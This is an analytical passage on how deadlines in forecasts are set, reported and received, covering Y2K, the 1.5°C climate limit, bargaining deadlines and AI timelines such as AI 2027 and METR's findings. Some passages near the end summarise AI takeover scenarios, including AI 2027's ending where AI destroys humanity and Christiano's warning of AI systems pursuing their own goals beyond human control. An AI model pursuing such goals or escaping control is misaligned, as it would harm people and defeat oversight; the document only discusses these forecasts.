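The Australian economist John Quiggin made the best case that the response to Y2K was excessive. If repairs had prevented a disaster, organisations that did little should have suffered one. Italy and Russia started late and spent much less than the United States, and many schools and small businesses made few preparations, but hardly any of them had serious trouble.

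Engineers who worked on the repairs, such as the British software expert Martyn Thomas, replied that they had found and fixed many faults that would have caused real damage. Countries and businesses that started late also benefited from other people's work, because suppliers sold the same repaired software everywhere. Some countries depended less on computers, and a small business could often fix a fault after it appeared.

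Both arguments have merit because they concern different questions. Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary and that predictions of social collapse were wrong, but it does not show that a large bank could safely have left its systems unchanged.

A listener who ignores prevention will lose too much trust in a source whose warnings helped people prevent the predicted events. In the Bayesian example, suppose people usually act on a reliable source's warnings and prevent half of the events that would otherwise have occurred. The source's firm predictions then come true only 40% of the time, and one failure reduces the listener's confidence in the source from 70% to about 61%, rather than to 34%.

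People can use the same reasoning to excuse any failed prediction, so a claim of successful prevention needs separate evidence. Programmers could provide it by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a program and seeing whether it failed. Nobody can run such a test for a nuclear war or an epidemic that did not happen.

A similar computer deadline falls on 19 January 2038, when many older systems that count time in seconds from the start of 1970 will run out of room for the number. How readily organisations pay for repairs may suggest whether they remember the year 2000 as a success or a false alarm.

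### Passing 1.5°C

The world is about to miss the 1.5°C target. The year 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the pre-industrial average. In October 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that humanity had failed to avoid overshooting the limit in the next few years.

The warming limit refers to long-term warming, so different averaging methods may give different years for when the world crosses it, and people won't all see it happen on the same day. Some will think the world passed the limit in 2024, and others may not hear about it until the 2030s.

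The effect of the crossing on trust in scientists should depend on what people thought scientists had predicted. Someone who heard that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 would find a crossing around 2030 close to the prediction, while someone who heard that catastrophe would begin at 1.5°C would see an ordinary day afterwards as a failed prediction. In the Bayesian example, the first person's confidence would rise and the second person's would fall sharply, although both had observed the same warming. Neither change would be much evidence for or against the emissions pathways that scientists published, because governments did not follow them.

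Critics of the term "tipping point" also feared that people would give up once the world had crossed 1.5°C. Polls since the end of 2024 offer some early evidence. In the American and Canadian surveys from the second half of 2025, only about one in ten people gave a fatalistic answer.

These figures do not suggest that a year above 1.5°C caused most people to give up, but they are weak evidence about the effect of passing that limit. The questions were about climate change in general, and many respondents may not have known that the world had spent a year above 1.5°C. The polls also did not follow the same people over time, so they cannot show whether a minority became fatalistic because of it.

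The effect on trust is harder to test with polls like these, since people may distrust climate scientists for political reasons unrelated to a deadline. Researchers could learn more by asking people now what they expect to happen at 1.5°C and how much they trust climate scientists, then asking the same people again after scientists report that long-term warming has passed the limit. If failed expectations damage trust, the drop should be largest among those who had expected sudden catastrophe.

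## How policy-makers and opponents use deadlines

Politicians can write a deadline into law, postpone it, or quote it against the people who announced it. In 2019 Asayama and colleagues warned that the "12 years" slogan could push governments into bad decisions, and enough has happened since then to check much of their argument.

### The case against climate deadlines

Cutting emissions slows the carbon clock's countdown, but a government that wants to meet the deadline can also look for ways to extend it, two of which Asayama and colleagues described.

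Overshoot means letting warming pass the limit for some decades and bringing it back down later. The world can then emit more now, provided someone removes the excess CO2 from the air afterwards. For example, counting on removing 200 Gt of CO2 later would extend the current budget for 1.5°C from about 3.5 years of constant emissions to about eight.

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. It would work quickly but leave the CO2 in place. Asayama and colleagues compared it to borrowing time that only large-scale carbon removal could repay. Without that removal, the cooling would have to continue indefinitely. The comparison comes from psychological research on scarcity, in which people short of money or time concentrate on the immediate problem and borrow too much.

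Asayama and colleagues also expected political side effects. Leaders might use talk of an emergency to justify authoritarian measures. Policies might count as successful because they met a date, even if they were unjust or unsustainable. Alarm would appeal mainly to people already worried and alienate others, making bipartisan policy harder. They wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly.

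### How governments bought time

The warning about overshoot has held up best. According to Resilience, an environmental website, it was still taboo in 2022 to say publicly that the 1.5°C target was lost, and the idea of overshoot then gradually became mainstream. By October 2025 the UN secretary-general was using it.

The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2024), however, accepted overshoot without excusing governments. He blamed them for the failure and argued that the world must return to 1.5°C as quickly as possible. This demands more of governments than dropping the limit would. Reversing each 0.1°C of warming would mean removing roughly 220 Gt of CO2, or about five years of current emissions. A government that accepts overshoot but has no plan to pay for removal is using overshoot as an excuse, as critics feared.

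Solar geoengineering has made much less progress. Asayama and colleagues (2021) suggested that politicians might turn to it, and to carbon removal, to avoid blame for missing a temperature target. By the end of 2025, no government had deployed solar geoengineering. Britain was funding research that included small outdoor experiments, while Tennessee and Florida had banned the practice.

Some governments have bought time by dropping or postponing a deadline they might soon have had to answer for, while keeping a later one that their successors would face. Scotland's government declared a climate emergency in April 2019, and later that year its parliament set a legal target of cutting emissions by 75% from 1990 levels by 2030. In 2024, after official advisers said the target could not be met, the government dropped it but kept its 2045 date for net zero. In 2023 the British prime minister,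 Rishi Sunak, postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035 but kept the national net-zero target for 2050.

Campaigners and researchers reset dates too. Hulme writes in *Deadline-ism* that by the time a well-known 100-month countdown expired in 2016, a research institute was already saying that emissions had to start falling after 2020, which in effect gave the world another 50 months. Prince Charles had moved his own deadline to 2050.

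### What emergency declarations did

Governments have issued more than 2,000 climate emergency declarations, but few of the feared emergency powers have followed. *The Public Law Paradoxes of Climate Emergency Declarations* (Stacey, 2022) explains that these declarations are not legal states of emergency. Parliaments and councils issue most of them, and the declarations do not authorise measures such as evacuation or the seizure of property. Wight found that established organisations in Britain were more inclined to reject emergency language than to exploit it.

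Calls for authoritarian climate policy are also older than the slogan. *The climate emergency* (Hayes, 2021) traced one to a 2009 book by the scientist James Lovelock.

President Trump's declaration of a national energy emergency in January 2025 has been the most prominent use of emergency powers in energy policy since then. It was meant partly to speed up fossil-fuel projects, the opposite of what climate campaigners wanted. American presidents have declared dozens of national emergencies since the 1970s, so climate rhetoric may not have influenced this one. But it shows that campaigners cannot control who benefits from the language of emergency.

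Many declarations by British councils reduced climate policy to a date. The University of Exeter analysed 237 of them and found that 159 (67%) set a deadline for decarbonisation, most often 2030. Some deadlines covered the council's whole area, while others covered only the council's own activities, such as its buildings and vehicles, which makes the same date much easier to meet.

Results have lagged behind these promises. Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric* reported a review of 376 British councils, about 79% of which had declared an emergency. The charity found many examples of useful action but said councils aiming for 2030 needed to give the target much more weight in their decisions. It also blamed a lack of money and guidance from central government.

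Australian research on climate emergency declarations is more favourable. *Implications of declaration of climate emergency on Australian local government policy* (2025) concluded that declarations had influenced council policies in Victoria, although equity needed more attention. *Beyond the words*, an article by the campaign group Climate Emergency Declaration, welcomed similar findings as a vindication but listed the effect on emissions as an open question.

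The Green New Deal, a proposal by left-wing Democrats in the US Congress, is a counterexample to the idea that deadlines narrow policy to one number. Asayama (2021), in *Threshold, budget and deadline*, acknowledged that the proposal grew out of the urgency of the 12-year deadline but also covered health care, housing and guaranteed jobs. Congress never adopted it, so nobody knows how much of that breadth a final law would have kept.

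### What deadlines did for campaigners

Defenders of deadlines see them as ordinary planning tools. In *Don't kill climate deadlines*, Sou (2019) argued that a plan needs targets and dates, and that anyone willing to accept more warming can adjust the numbers and prepare to pay for the damage. Sou thereby answers the objection that a deadline must mark a threshold for sudden disaster, but also concedes that the date is negotiable, which the "12 years" headlines did not mention.

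Another defence is that the countdown organised a movement. Ricochet, a Canadian news outlet, argued that a clear goal, high stakes and a deadline brought new people and energy to climate campaigning. It linked the growth of Extinction Rebellion, the school strikes and the Green New Deal to the effort to stay below 1.5°C.

Some of these campaigns predate the slogan. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, and activists had founded Extinction Rebellion that spring, months before the headlines. Stacey dates the campaign for emergency declarations to 2016. But these movements grew most in 2019, and the University of Sheffield's *Climate emergencies* credits the school strikes with helping to bring about declarations by local authorities. The deadline probably gave existing campaigns a simple message backed by the IPCC's authority.

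Some activists distrust official deadlines for much the same reason that critics distrust activists' deadlines. Kenis's *A Race Against the Clock* describes how new climate movements reject scenarios with movable dates and promises about the future, and try to make the present the moment of decision.

Even critics accept that deadlines can mobilise people. Hayes called emergency rhetoric useful for mobilisation but a poor approach to policy. Mike Hulme, a co-author of the 2019 critique, told Grist (2025) that the 1.5°C target may have helped mobilise people at first but did not help with the long-term task. He preferred the way people treat the UN's development goals, which also have a 2030 deadline. If governments miss them, they will keep reducing poverty and improving sanitation, and nobody will say it is too late. The example suggests that a deadline does less harm when whoever sets it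 explains what should happen afterwards.

### Whether legislators know the date

A deadline can guide legislators only if they know what it requires. In *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*, Kenny and Geese (2025) tested whether people knew the IPCC's widely reported statement that global emissions had to peak by 2025 to keep 1.5°C within reach. In autumn 2023, they asked 100 British members of parliament (MPs) and 2,002 members of the British public when emissions had to peak. They also asked people in Canada, Chile and Germany. Respondents chose from six years, at five-year intervals from 2025 to 2050.

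| Group | Chose 2025 (correct) | Chose 2030 | Chose 2040 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| British MPs | 14.9% | 30.8% | 31.1% |
| British public | 14.2% | 31.8% | 34.3% |
| Canadian public | 11.3% | 30.7% | 35.5% |
| Chilean public | 13.9% | 37.3% | 32.5% |
| German public | 9.9% | 26.3% | 37.6% |

Someone choosing at random would pick the right year about 17% of the time, so no group did better than chance.

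Among MPs, 26.5% of Labour members and 8.6% of Conservatives chose 2025. If the sample matched the make-up of the House of Commons, that is about eight of 30 Labour MPs and five of 54 Conservatives, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Labour and Conservative voters showed a similar but smaller gap. In Britain, Canada and Germany, people who worried more about climate change tended to be closer to the right answer.

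Kenny and Geese suggested that people who chose 2050 might have been thinking of Britain's net-zero target. 2030 may be popular for a similar reason, since it is the year that "12 years" referred to and the deadline most of the councils set. People may remember the year from a famous deadline but not what has to happen by then.

Parliaments can still act on a deadline that few members could explain. After the IPCC's 2018 report, the UK government asked its official climate advisers to review the existing target, and a handful of specialists worked out the 2050 date. The House of Commons declared a climate emergency in May 2019, and net zero by 2050 became law the following month. Kenny and Geese's survey measured knowledge of only one finding, and they warned that politicians may have other reasons to act urgently. Still, the survey suggests that campaigners who want a date to affect policy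 should not rely on publicity alone.

### Three years that ended in 2020

The 2025 deadline followed an earlier one of 2020. In June 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had led the UN climate secretariat during the Paris negotiations, and five co-authors published "Three years to safeguard our climate" in Nature. They wrote that if emissions kept rising beyond 2020, or even stayed level, the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable. They also listed what the world needed to achieve by 2020.

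Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) checked the list after the three years ended. The table shows the targets that are easiest to measure.

| Target for 2020 | Latest figure available in June 2020 |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply at least 30% of electricity | 26.4% (2019) |
| Electric vehicles make up at least 15% of new car sales | 2.6% (2019) |
| At least 3% of buildings upgraded each year to zero or near-zero emissions | Under 1.5% renovated to any standard (2019) |
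| $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion (2018) |
| More than $810 billion a year in green bonds | Perhaps $255 billion (2019) |

Emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic but soon rebounded, and the projected total for 2026 is slightly above the 2018 level. Some of the other targets were met only a few years late. In 2023, renewables reached 30% of the world's electricity and electric vehicles passed 15% of new car sales.

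An opponent could count the appeal as another expired deadline. Figueres and her co-authors could reply that they were right about 1.5°C, since emissions kept rising and the world is now about to pass that limit. Their claim also covered the Paris Agreement's 2°C limit, and it is not yet clear whether the world will pass that one. The appeal set a deadline for action and said only that missing it would make the limits "almost unattainable", so the passing of the date could not by itself prove the appeal wrong.

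The 2020 deadline also did little to hold anyone accountable. Legal Planet pointed out that several targets concerned commitments or plans, which are hard to measure, and that the land-use target did not specify which countries had to act. In 2022 the IPCC published 2025 as the latest year for emissions to peak. The new date came from more recent modelling, but to a casual listener it sounded like the old deadline postponed by five years.

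### Deadlines that bind

Deadlines change how people bargain, but mostly at the end. In experiments published in 1988, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker gave pairs of players a few minutes to agree on how to divide lottery tickets, which determined each player's chance of winning a prize. If they failed to agree in time, neither won anything. A large share of the agreements came in the final seconds. Changes to the game affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing. Lawsuits also tend to settle late. Gerald Williams reported in 1983 that 70% of the civil cases in one sample settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial.

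Negotiators have reason to wait when delay does them little harm, because the other side may give in first and conceding early looks weak. At the deadline, they suddenly have much more to lose by refusing an offer. Suppose two parties are dividing $100 and one offers the other $40 in the last minute. If the talks really end then, refusing means getting nothing. But if the second party expects to resume the next day and get $50, and the delay costs only $2, refusing is worth $48, so the second party will reject the $40 and the deadline will have no effect.

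Britain was due to leave the European Union on 29 March 2019, but that date could be extended if all the governments agreed, and they agreed three times. The transition period that followed was due to end on 31 December 2020. That deadline became fixed when Britain let the last chance to extend it pass, and negotiators reached a trade deal a week before it, on 24 December.

The "12 years" climate deadline resembles the first kind, except that nobody has to agree to an extension. No talks end on the final day, and no government loses anything in particular. An enforceable climate deadline might produce agreement, but probably late, and delay does more harm here than in a lawsuit because emissions use up the carbon budget while governments wait.

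Unlike a slogan, a deadline set in law allows courts to hold a government to account before the final date. Britain's Climate Change Act requires the government to set legally binding limits on emissions for successive five-year periods and to have plans for meeting them. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans did not satisfy the act.

A parliament can repeal its own deadlines. *New parliament considerably ‘greener’ than its predecessor, MP survey suggests* (2024) reported that all three of Britain's major parties had promised at that year's election to keep the 2050 net zero target, and that 81% of the remaining Conservative MPs supported it. The Conservative leadership abandoned the target the following spring. In April 2025, according to ECIU's *Confusion among MPs over net zero*, only 40% of Conservative MPs still supported it. Each figure probably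 comes from about 20 Conservative MPs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

### Resistance to alarm

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a theory of psychological reactance, the urge to resist a message that seems to threaten one's freedom. Speakers who use a deadline to tell people they must act now could provoke this urge, especially if they also choose the remedy. Unlike a fatalist, someone showing reactance may think the action would work but resent the pressure to take it.

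Some evidence is consistent with this. In the 63-country study, the "doom and gloom" message reduced support for climate policy among sceptics. They may have felt pressured or found the message unbelievable, and the study did not separate the two. Marie Claire Brisbois, who took part in a review of emergency framing, warned in a University of Sussex summary that the evidence on how people respond to time pressure is ambiguous.

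The effects of alarming words are easier to test than those of deadlines. In *Upping the ante*, Feldman and Hart (2021) varied whether Twitter news posts used "climate emergency", "climate crisis" or "climate change", and examined whether the effects depended on readers' politics. The term did not change people's engagement with the issue, but "climate emergency" made the news seem less credible than "climate change" did.

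Partisan distrust also extends to messages that aren't alarming. In the British experiment on doom headlines, right-leaning participants rated the standard climate headlines as more manipulative than left-leaning participants did. Removing the deadline from a message may therefore do little to persuade people who distrust its source or dislike the policies associated with it.

### Lists of failed predictions

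Opponents of climate policy collect predictions whose deadlines have passed. The best-known collection comes from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against environmental regulation. In September 2019 it published newspaper cuttings covering about 50 years of what it called failed "eco-pocalyptic" predictions.

Such lists are persuasive partly because they mix different kinds of claim. Legal Planet, which supports climate action, included two kinds in its own short list: the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 statement that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and Al Gore's 2006 warning that the world would reach a point of no return within ten years without drastic measures. Ehrlich's event deadline failed, whereas Gore set an action deadline, so the lack of a disaster by 2016 could not prove him wrong. Listing the two together makes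 both look like predictions of disasters that never came.

Legal Planet asserted that opponents use missed deadlines effectively against climate policy. Lists of missed deadlines are good evidence that opponents use them, but Legal Planet offered no data on their effect, and Rode and Fischbeck counted expired forecasts without measuring opinions. Readers who seek out such a list may already reject climate policy, in which case it gives them an argument for a view they would hold anyway. Average belief in climate change across the 63 countries was still high several years after many of these dates had passed, so any damage has not been widespread. Missed deadlines could still influence undecided voters, or politicians looking for a reason to abandon a costly target.

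To measure the effect of publicizing expired deadlines, researchers could show a list of them to a random half of a sample, then ask everyone about their trust in climate scientists and support for specific policies, both immediately and some weeks later. They could show another group the same list with event and action deadlines separated to test how much of any effect comes from mixing the two.

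## How AI timelines were published, reported and received

A similar list of failed predictions about AI would probably include *AI 2027* because its title contains a year. It is too early to include it, since 2027 has not begun, but its authors have already moved their dates later and then earlier, and journalists have reported both changes.

### A year as a title

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a defined capability. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents one as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. During 2027, AI takes over the company's programming and then its research, and improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, meaning it far exceeds human ability. In one ending, people slow the development down, and in the other they race ahead and the AI destroys humanity.

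The AI 2027 team included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who has a strong record in forecasting competitions. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. They called the scenario their best guess and said their goal was predictive accuracy, but also that it depicted one of many possible futures. With so many specific steps, the scenario will almost certainly be wrong in places.

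The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the one its authors thought most likely (the mode) for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their medians were later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had matched the title from January 2024, when the team began the first draft, until two months before publication.

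The main objection to the title AI 2027 is that a bare year does not show how probable the forecast is. The text mentioned uncertainty several times, but a note explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year was added on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. By the authors' own count, almost a million people had visited the website in the first few weeks.

Critics also objected to the model behind the date. One of its two methods extrapolated the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve in which the length first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. An endless series of such doublings fits into a limited time:

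4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, the length of task AI can complete becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. A forecaster may reasonably expect progress to accelerate, but choosing a curve that reaches infinity by a fixed date regardless of the starting point largely means assuming the conclusion. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

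### How newspapers reported a delay

The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025, and newspapers reported on it in January. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opened with the news that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

The AI Futures Project replied that this coverage, which also appeared in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, contained substantial errors. Several articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. These articles compared the old modal year with a date the new model produced from median settings. They also treated the model's default output as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's settings.

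These errors make the delay look larger than it was. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, about three and a half years. A reader who compared the 2027 mode with Lifland's new median would see a delay of seven and a half years, more than half of which comes from comparing a mode with a median.

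The headlines also changed what the forecast was about. Kokotajlo had revised his estimate of when AI could write software without human help. The Daily Mirror, reporting this, promised to reveal "exactly how long is left" until the end of humanity, but neither he nor the model had given such a countdown.

The project shared responsibility for the confusion. It admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and a journalist looking for the old forecast would have found the title first.

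In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that humanity would pass a point of no return by 2030. From then until January 2026, his medians stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030, so the time left roughly halved rather than staying constant. Lifland's median moved much earlier, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Someone who had trusted his 2021 date would have had almost three decades less to prepare than they expected, a much larger revision than the delay that made headlines.

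### Grading the predictions for 2025

People can check parts of a detailed scenario early, an advantage over a bare date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, one year of the scenario takes about 18 months.

The scenario's accuracy varied by measure. It had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The best actual score was 74.5%, up from a starting point of 72%, which was less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, whereas a company in the scenario reached that level in June.

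The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping predictions by category gave 58–66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress in the length of coding tasks was 104% of the expected pace by one curve and 66% by another, because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work and had an interest in the result, but they chose a summary near the low end and published the alternatives.

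If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Newer data raised the estimated pace to about 75% in July 2026 and to 70–90% in August.

### The dates move earlier

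The forecasts became shorter in April, August and November 2026. The project also changed which milestone it emphasised, so the dates need careful sorting.

An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. AGI, as defined above, would normally arrive last of the three.

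| Published | Milestone | Statistic | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Modal year | 2027 | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | Median | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median | November 2027 | January 2030 |
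| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | More likely than not | During 2027 | During 2027 |
| November 2026 | AGI | 35–65% chance | Before 2028 | Before 2028 |

A difference between two rows shows a change of mind only if both rows give the same statistic for the same milestone. The newspapers mistakenly compared figures without checking this.

The April revision rested partly on new data and partly on judgement. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing faster than the team had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the task length that he thought an Automated Coder would need to manage, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple trend that doubles every four months, the lower requirement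 alone removes about 1.6 doublings and brings the date forward by about six months. That is about a third of the year and a half or so by which his date moved.

For the August forecast, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates the amount above 1:

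months left = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 at the time, that the amount above 1 would double every 5 months, and that an uplift of 20 was required. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The inputs are uncertain enough to move the date by a year in either direction. An experiment by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures too low. In a survey of Anthropic's staff, the average estimate was 4. With an uplift of 1.2 and the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives May 2029. With an uplift of 2 but a doubling time of 3.5 months, which Lifland and colleagues derived from the staff surveys, it gives November 2027.

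The published ranges showed how uncertain the forecasts were. Kokotajlo put 80% probability on an Automated Coder arriving between January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A headline based on either median would have left out most of that information.

### The November update

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gave the main figures. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's internal models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. The public version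 of its report omitted the evidence for an important step, the judgement that growth in computing power did not explain the change.

Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This is close to what the two central figures imply:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

If the true pace were 1.1, the result would be less than 1.1, and AI would hardly be speeding up its own development. If the pace were 2.8, the result would be about 2.4.

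The result surprised the forecasters. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November was less than 4%. He had also given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In the update, all the forecasters expected one in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They calculated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

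A result this unlikely under a model is a reason to doubt the model, and also some reason to doubt the measurement. Lifland and colleagues mainly revised the model, though they made their central claims conditional on METR being right and invited corrections. Their other calculations gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, so the conclusion did not depend on one extrapolation. But several of those calculations used Anthropic's own figures or staff reports, which could have the same bias.

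The project's headline said the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 After All". Ten months earlier, the project had criticised newspapers for implying confidence in that year. The new headline was easier to defend, because the authors now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was more likely than not, but it again left out the probability. The Chinese report's title describes Kokotajlo as changing his tune, much as the January headlines did when he revised his view in the opposite direction.

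Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, did not accept the new date. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility. He also thought many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going.

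### Anthropic's own date

In March 2025, before *AI 2027* appeared, Anthropic told the White House's science policy office that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and independently carry out tasks lasting days or weeks, and millions of copies could run at once.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an attempt in late 2025 to make this prediction testable. It proposed to count the prediction as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI was clearly unable to do any of the following with little or no human help:

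- carry out AI research and development;
- do the scientific research and development at most companies that people can do remotely;
- do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The probability was also unclear. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had elsewhere used phrases such as "could". Redwood Research assumed about 50%, so a miss would be only moderate evidence against Anthropic's judgement.

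To avoid waiting until 2027, the analysis worked backwards to the milestones that Anthropic should expect on the way.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI usually manages |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day's engineering work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks' work |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months' work |
| December 2026 | Not stated | Virtually all research engineering |
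| March 2027 | Not stated | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

These milestones proved harder to check than they look. The survey of Anthropic's staff found a fourfold speed-up in April 2026, which would put the company ahead of schedule, but Kokotajlo's August estimate of a twofold speed-up would put it behind. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and outsiders cannot see the work.

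The Redwood analysis put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. That estimate is more than a year old and predates METR's report. If the forecasts of November 2026 are roughly right, Anthropic may miss its date by months rather than years. Under the proposed test, a prediction that missed by six months would still count as false, and the public would probably hear only that the company had been wrong.

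### One warning, several numbers

Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making AI do what people intend, joined its board in 2026. In November he gave three lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quoted his opening claim that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano meant that AI systems would be in charge and pursuing their own goals, and that people would be no more able to stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military.

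Each outlet emphasized a different part of Christiano's message. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, called it a "three-year alarm bell". Constantin (2026) used a shorter period and a number in the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Patel (2026), a podcast interview titled *Paul Christiano*, had a headline saying that AI able to overthrow the government could be 12 months away. The claim in the interview itself was that superintelligence this powerful had a one in three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slowed down. Wells's subtitle said that AI would probably kill most of us, a stronger claim than Christiano's opening statement that many people would be reasonably likely to die.

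Christiano's estimates are consistent, though the headlines alone might suggest otherwise. He gave a one in three chance that AI becomes capable of a takeover within a year and a one in ten chance that it carries one out in that time. Together, these imply that if AI becomes able to take over within the year, there is about a 30% chance that it does so in the same period. The three-year figure is higher because it covers more time.

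His forecast gives a 90% chance that 2027 will end without a takeover. That outcome would be very weak evidence against his forecast, for the same reason as in the earlier Bayesian example. The headline "12 months away" does not prepare readers for it.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano also attached a demand to the warning. He wanted the companies to pause work on better algorithms until their security and their methods for controlling AI had caught up. In terms of Witte's model of fear appeals, this demand tells a handful of companies how to avert the danger, but gives most of his audience little to do except press for the pause.

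### An experiment with three dates

In March 2024, a year before *AI 2027*, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date makes people more concerned about AI. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with the year of arrival given as 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth received no timeline.

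Menon and Zhang report in their abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that had read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the fourth group, which had not, but were no more supportive of the policies.

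UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), reported that only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about job loss, but it also said that shorter timelines had made people slightly more anxious. The study's abstract is safer to rely on, and it does not support the idea that an earlier date is more alarming.

The 2060 result also does not show that a distant date works better. Only one version differed significantly from the control group, but the difference between the versions could easily be due to chance, as with the two articles in the "12 years" experiment. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, so the experiment could also have missed an effect as small as the one in the Norwegian study of tipping points.

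The researchers suggested that people may have found 2060 more believable. Another possibility is that many participants already expected early dates. In a campaign group's poll, reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49% of American adults expected AI to reach expert level within two years. If opinion was similar in March 2024, the 2026 date would have matched what about half of the participants already thought.

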